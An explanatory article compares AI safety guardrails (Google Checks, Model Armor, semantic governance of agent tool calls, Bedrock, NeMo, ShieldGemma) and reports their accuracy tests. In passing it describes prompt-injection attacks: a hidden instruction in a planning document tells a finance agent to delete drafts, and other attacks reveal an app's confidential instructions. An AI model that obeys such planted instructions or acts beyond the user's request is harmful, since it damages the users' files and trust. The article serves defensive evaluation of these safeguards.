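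Google turned the adjustable filters off by default starting with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, a code example in Google's documentation still marks a medium threshold as the default, so developers should set the level themselves. They can't adjust the separate filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* notes that the adjustable filters cover only replies, not prompts. They are also part of Gemini, whereas Checks accepts text from any model. One advantage is that Google doesn't update the filters for a model it has already released, so a threshold keeps its meaning until the developer changes models.

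Model Armor is more like Checks, since it screens both prompts and replies and also works for apps hosted outside Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes filters for the same four categories and for child sexual abuse material, as well as detectors for prompt injection, jailbreaks, sensitive data and malicious links. Model Armor can also scan PDFs, Office files and some images. The developer picks one of three confidence levels instead of a numerical threshold, then chooses whether to log or block violations. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the calling service has to stop the message.

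At the rates on Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page, an app that handled a million 200-token messages in a month would pay only $19.80.

Model Armor covers five of the eight Checks policies, at least in part, but has no preset category for harmful medical advice, violence or profanity. Checks can also use the user's prompt when it scores a reply. Model Armor inspects each message independently and keeps no history, so it would have to assess "Yes, but only half a tablet" without the question as context. These differences could justify applying for Checks for a health app, but a company that is mainly concerned about prompt injection has little reason to wait for it.

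Google Cloud also suggests using "Gemini as a filter" for rules that no preset category covers. A second, cheaper Gemini model checks each message against the developer's written instructions. The homework company could use this to keep its chatbot off the subject of alcohol without making the filter stricter about chemistry. An airline could include its fare rules in the instructions and have the second model check every answer against them. Google calls missed violations "extremely rare" but gives no figures. The extra model call also adds cost and delay.

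Checks does not appear in Google Cloud's comparison of safety tools for Gemini. But Google defines dangerous content in nearly the same words for Checks, Model Armor and the Gemini filters, which suggests the three products share a list of policies. They may still use different classifiers.

### The missing jailbreak setting

Hurley said in 2024 that developers using Checks could turn on jailbreak prevention, but none of the eight policies that Google documents for the Guardrails API covers jailbreaks or prompt injection. Google may have dropped the feature or offer it privately to approved customers, or Hurley may have been describing a plan.

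Checks partly closes this gap by scoring the model's replies. If someone tricks the model into writing abuse, the harassment policy can still flag it. But Checks may miss an attack that produces an inoffensive reply, such as one that reveals the app's confidential instructions. It also offers no documented protection when a hijacked agent takes an action instead of writing something harmful. A developer with access to Checks would still need another tool for these cases.

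### Judging an action instead of a text

Google's newest guardrail, semantic governance policies, checks the actions an AI agent proposes. Faisal (2026), in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*, dates its preview to 20 November 2026. When an agent's model proposes a tool call, Agent Gateway intercepts it before the agent receives it. According to Google Cloud, the gateway sends the call to a policy engine, along with the chat history and the company's rules. A language model in the engine then checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and follows the rules. If the call fails either test, the engine replaces it with a denial message, and the tool never runs.

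*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor. When the agent reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete some drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

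A content classifier would be little help here. An email containing quarterly results can be polite, accurate and free of anything dangerous, yet may be unlawful to send to some recipients. To assess the action, the filter needs information about who asked for it, who will receive the email and whether the results are public yet. The check also has to happen before the action, because the app may be unable to recover a deleted file or a sent email.

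Actions are easier to judge than text in one respect. A tool call specifies a tool and its settings, and a network log records where a phone sent data, so a reviewer can compare either with a written rule. Semantic governance is therefore more like the Checks privacy scanner in its approach than the Guardrails API is.

Google nevertheless uses a language model as the judge for this comparison, and warns that its verdicts "may vary". Google recommends a trial period in which the judge records verdicts without enforcing them. The judge has access only to the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so one of these has to include the date of the earnings announcement. The judge does not evaluate streamed replies.

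Some rules don't need a language model to judge them. One of Google's examples forbids automatic refunds above $75, and a line of ordinary code could enforce that limit the same way every time. A language model is more useful when the rule depends on the meaning of earlier messages, such as whether a manager has really approved an invoice.

Semantic governance and Checks barely overlap. A command to delete a folder of drafts contains no hate speech or profanity and would probably pass all eight Checks policies. Semantic governance examines only tool calls, so it would not have checked the Air Canada chatbot's answer about bereavement fares. Google Cloud pairs semantic governance, which checks intent, with Model Armor, which scans prompts and replies. A developer can attach Model Armor to Agent Gateway too, as Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains.

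### Tools from other companies

Amazon's closest equivalent to the Guardrails API is InvokeGuardrailChecks, an addition to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, tried it in June 2026, soon after its release. Like Checks, InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores and leaves the decision to the app, but it also detects prompt attacks.

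AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests calling the API before an agent runs a tool and again when the tool returns a result. This helps against hidden instructions. The API looks for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal information, but AWS lists no check for whether the user wanted the action.

Microsoft's hosted service, Azure AI Content Safety, rates the severity of harmful text and images and separately checks for prompt attacks. OpenAI's moderation API scores text by category. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a study of five commercial services, lists the API as free to use, which makes it an easy first filter for a small app.

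Meta's Llama Guard, like ShieldGemma, is a model that developers download and run themselves. The app's messages can stay on the developer's own servers, and an outage at Google or Amazon doesn't disable the filter, but the developer has to pay for the hardware. Google's *ShieldGemma* page lists text models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest needs about 54 GB of memory to hold its weights.

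NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails coordinates filters rather than classifying text itself. A developer lists the models to use in a configuration file and specifies which ones should check inputs and which should check outputs. NeMo sends them the text, interprets their results and returns a refusal if they find a violation. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* lists the company's Nemotron models, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard among the options, and NeMo can also call outside services. NeMo's accuracy therefore depends on which filters it runs.

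The way NeMo runs a filter can also affect the filter's results. Google trained ShieldGemma to answer yes or no about one policy at a time, but NVIDIA's sample prompt for ShieldGemma lists four policies and asks one question about all four. Google's published results may not hold for that combined prompt, and a single yes doesn't tell the developer which policy the text broke.

Some newer filter models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, generate written reasoning before a verdict. If a model uses up its token limit while reasoning, it returns an empty answer, which NeMo typically treats as unsafe. A developer who sets the limit too low could therefore end up blocking harmless messages.

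### What accuracy tests have found

Google has published detailed results for ShieldGemma, although they are now mostly of historical interest. *ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper by Google's ShieldGemma team, explains how the model produces a score. The model reads the text and a policy, then assigns probabilities to the words "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the text violates the policy. With the settings used in the tests, the score is

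P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.75.

The team generated much of its data with AART, which uses a language model to write adversarial prompts. It combined 100,000 synthetic examples with 20,000 variations and 14,000 examples from an Anthropic dataset, then selected 15,000 to label. Three people rated each example, and the majority vote determined its label. The team used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing.

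The paper reports results as F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). For example, a filter with 80% precision and 86% recall has an F1 of about 0.83. On Google's own test prompts, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model scored 0.828, against 0.782 for OpenAI's moderation API and 0.810 for a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. These prompts came from the same process as ShieldGemma's training data, which probably favoured it.

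Tests on other organisations' data are more informative. On 1,680 examples published by OpenAI, the same ShieldGemma model scored 0.821, OpenAI's API 0.790, and the first two versions of Llama Guard 0.758 and 0.761. On ToxicChat, which has about 10,000 user prompts, ShieldGemma scored 0.694 and OpenAI's API 0.254. A filter's score evidently depends heavily on the test, partly because each dataset defines harm differently.

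In the ShieldGemma team's own results table, WildGuard, another downloadable filter, scored 0.708 on ToxicChat and narrowly beat the two smaller ShieldGemma models, although the team writes that all its models outperform every rival. The F1 figures for filters that return probabilities are also optimistic because they use whichever threshold worked best on the test data, while a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the messages it will apply to.

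The study by Hartmann and colleagues is independent of the companies it covers, and it reports missed violations and false positives separately. The researchers sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024, using four datasets of hateful and harmless text. The table shows results for two of the datasets: Civil Comments, which contains longer comments with mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

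| Service | Explicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged | Implied hate missed | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Google Natural Language API | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |

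Every service missed a larger share of the implied hate. Google's Natural Language API missed the least in both sets, but only by flagging more than half of the harmless text. Its errors were worse for some groups. It labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, when only half of them were. The services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech.

Thresholds explain some of the errors. On a third dataset, of mostly machine-written implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it had about an 83% chance of scoring a random hateful text above a random harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

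The study is a poor guide to which product to buy in late 2026. Amazon Comprehend is a separate service from Bedrock Guardrails, and Azure Content Moderator is separate from Azure AI Content Safety. The companies may have changed their classifiers since 2024. The researchers also tested only hate speech, so their results don't measure how well any service detects dangerous advice or prompt injection.

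Checks was not among the five services and has no published error rates, so there is no sound basis for ranking its accuracy. ShieldGemma's results can't be used instead, because Google has not said that Checks uses ShieldGemma. Results from Google's other classifiers are not a reliable guide either, because they vary widely. On the same harmless comments, one of Perspective and the Natural Language API flagged 3.3% and the other flagged 58.4%. A developer with access to Checks could run it and a rival on the same labelled messages from their own app. If they set the thresholds so that both filters flag the same share of harmless messages, the better filter is the one that misses fewer violations.
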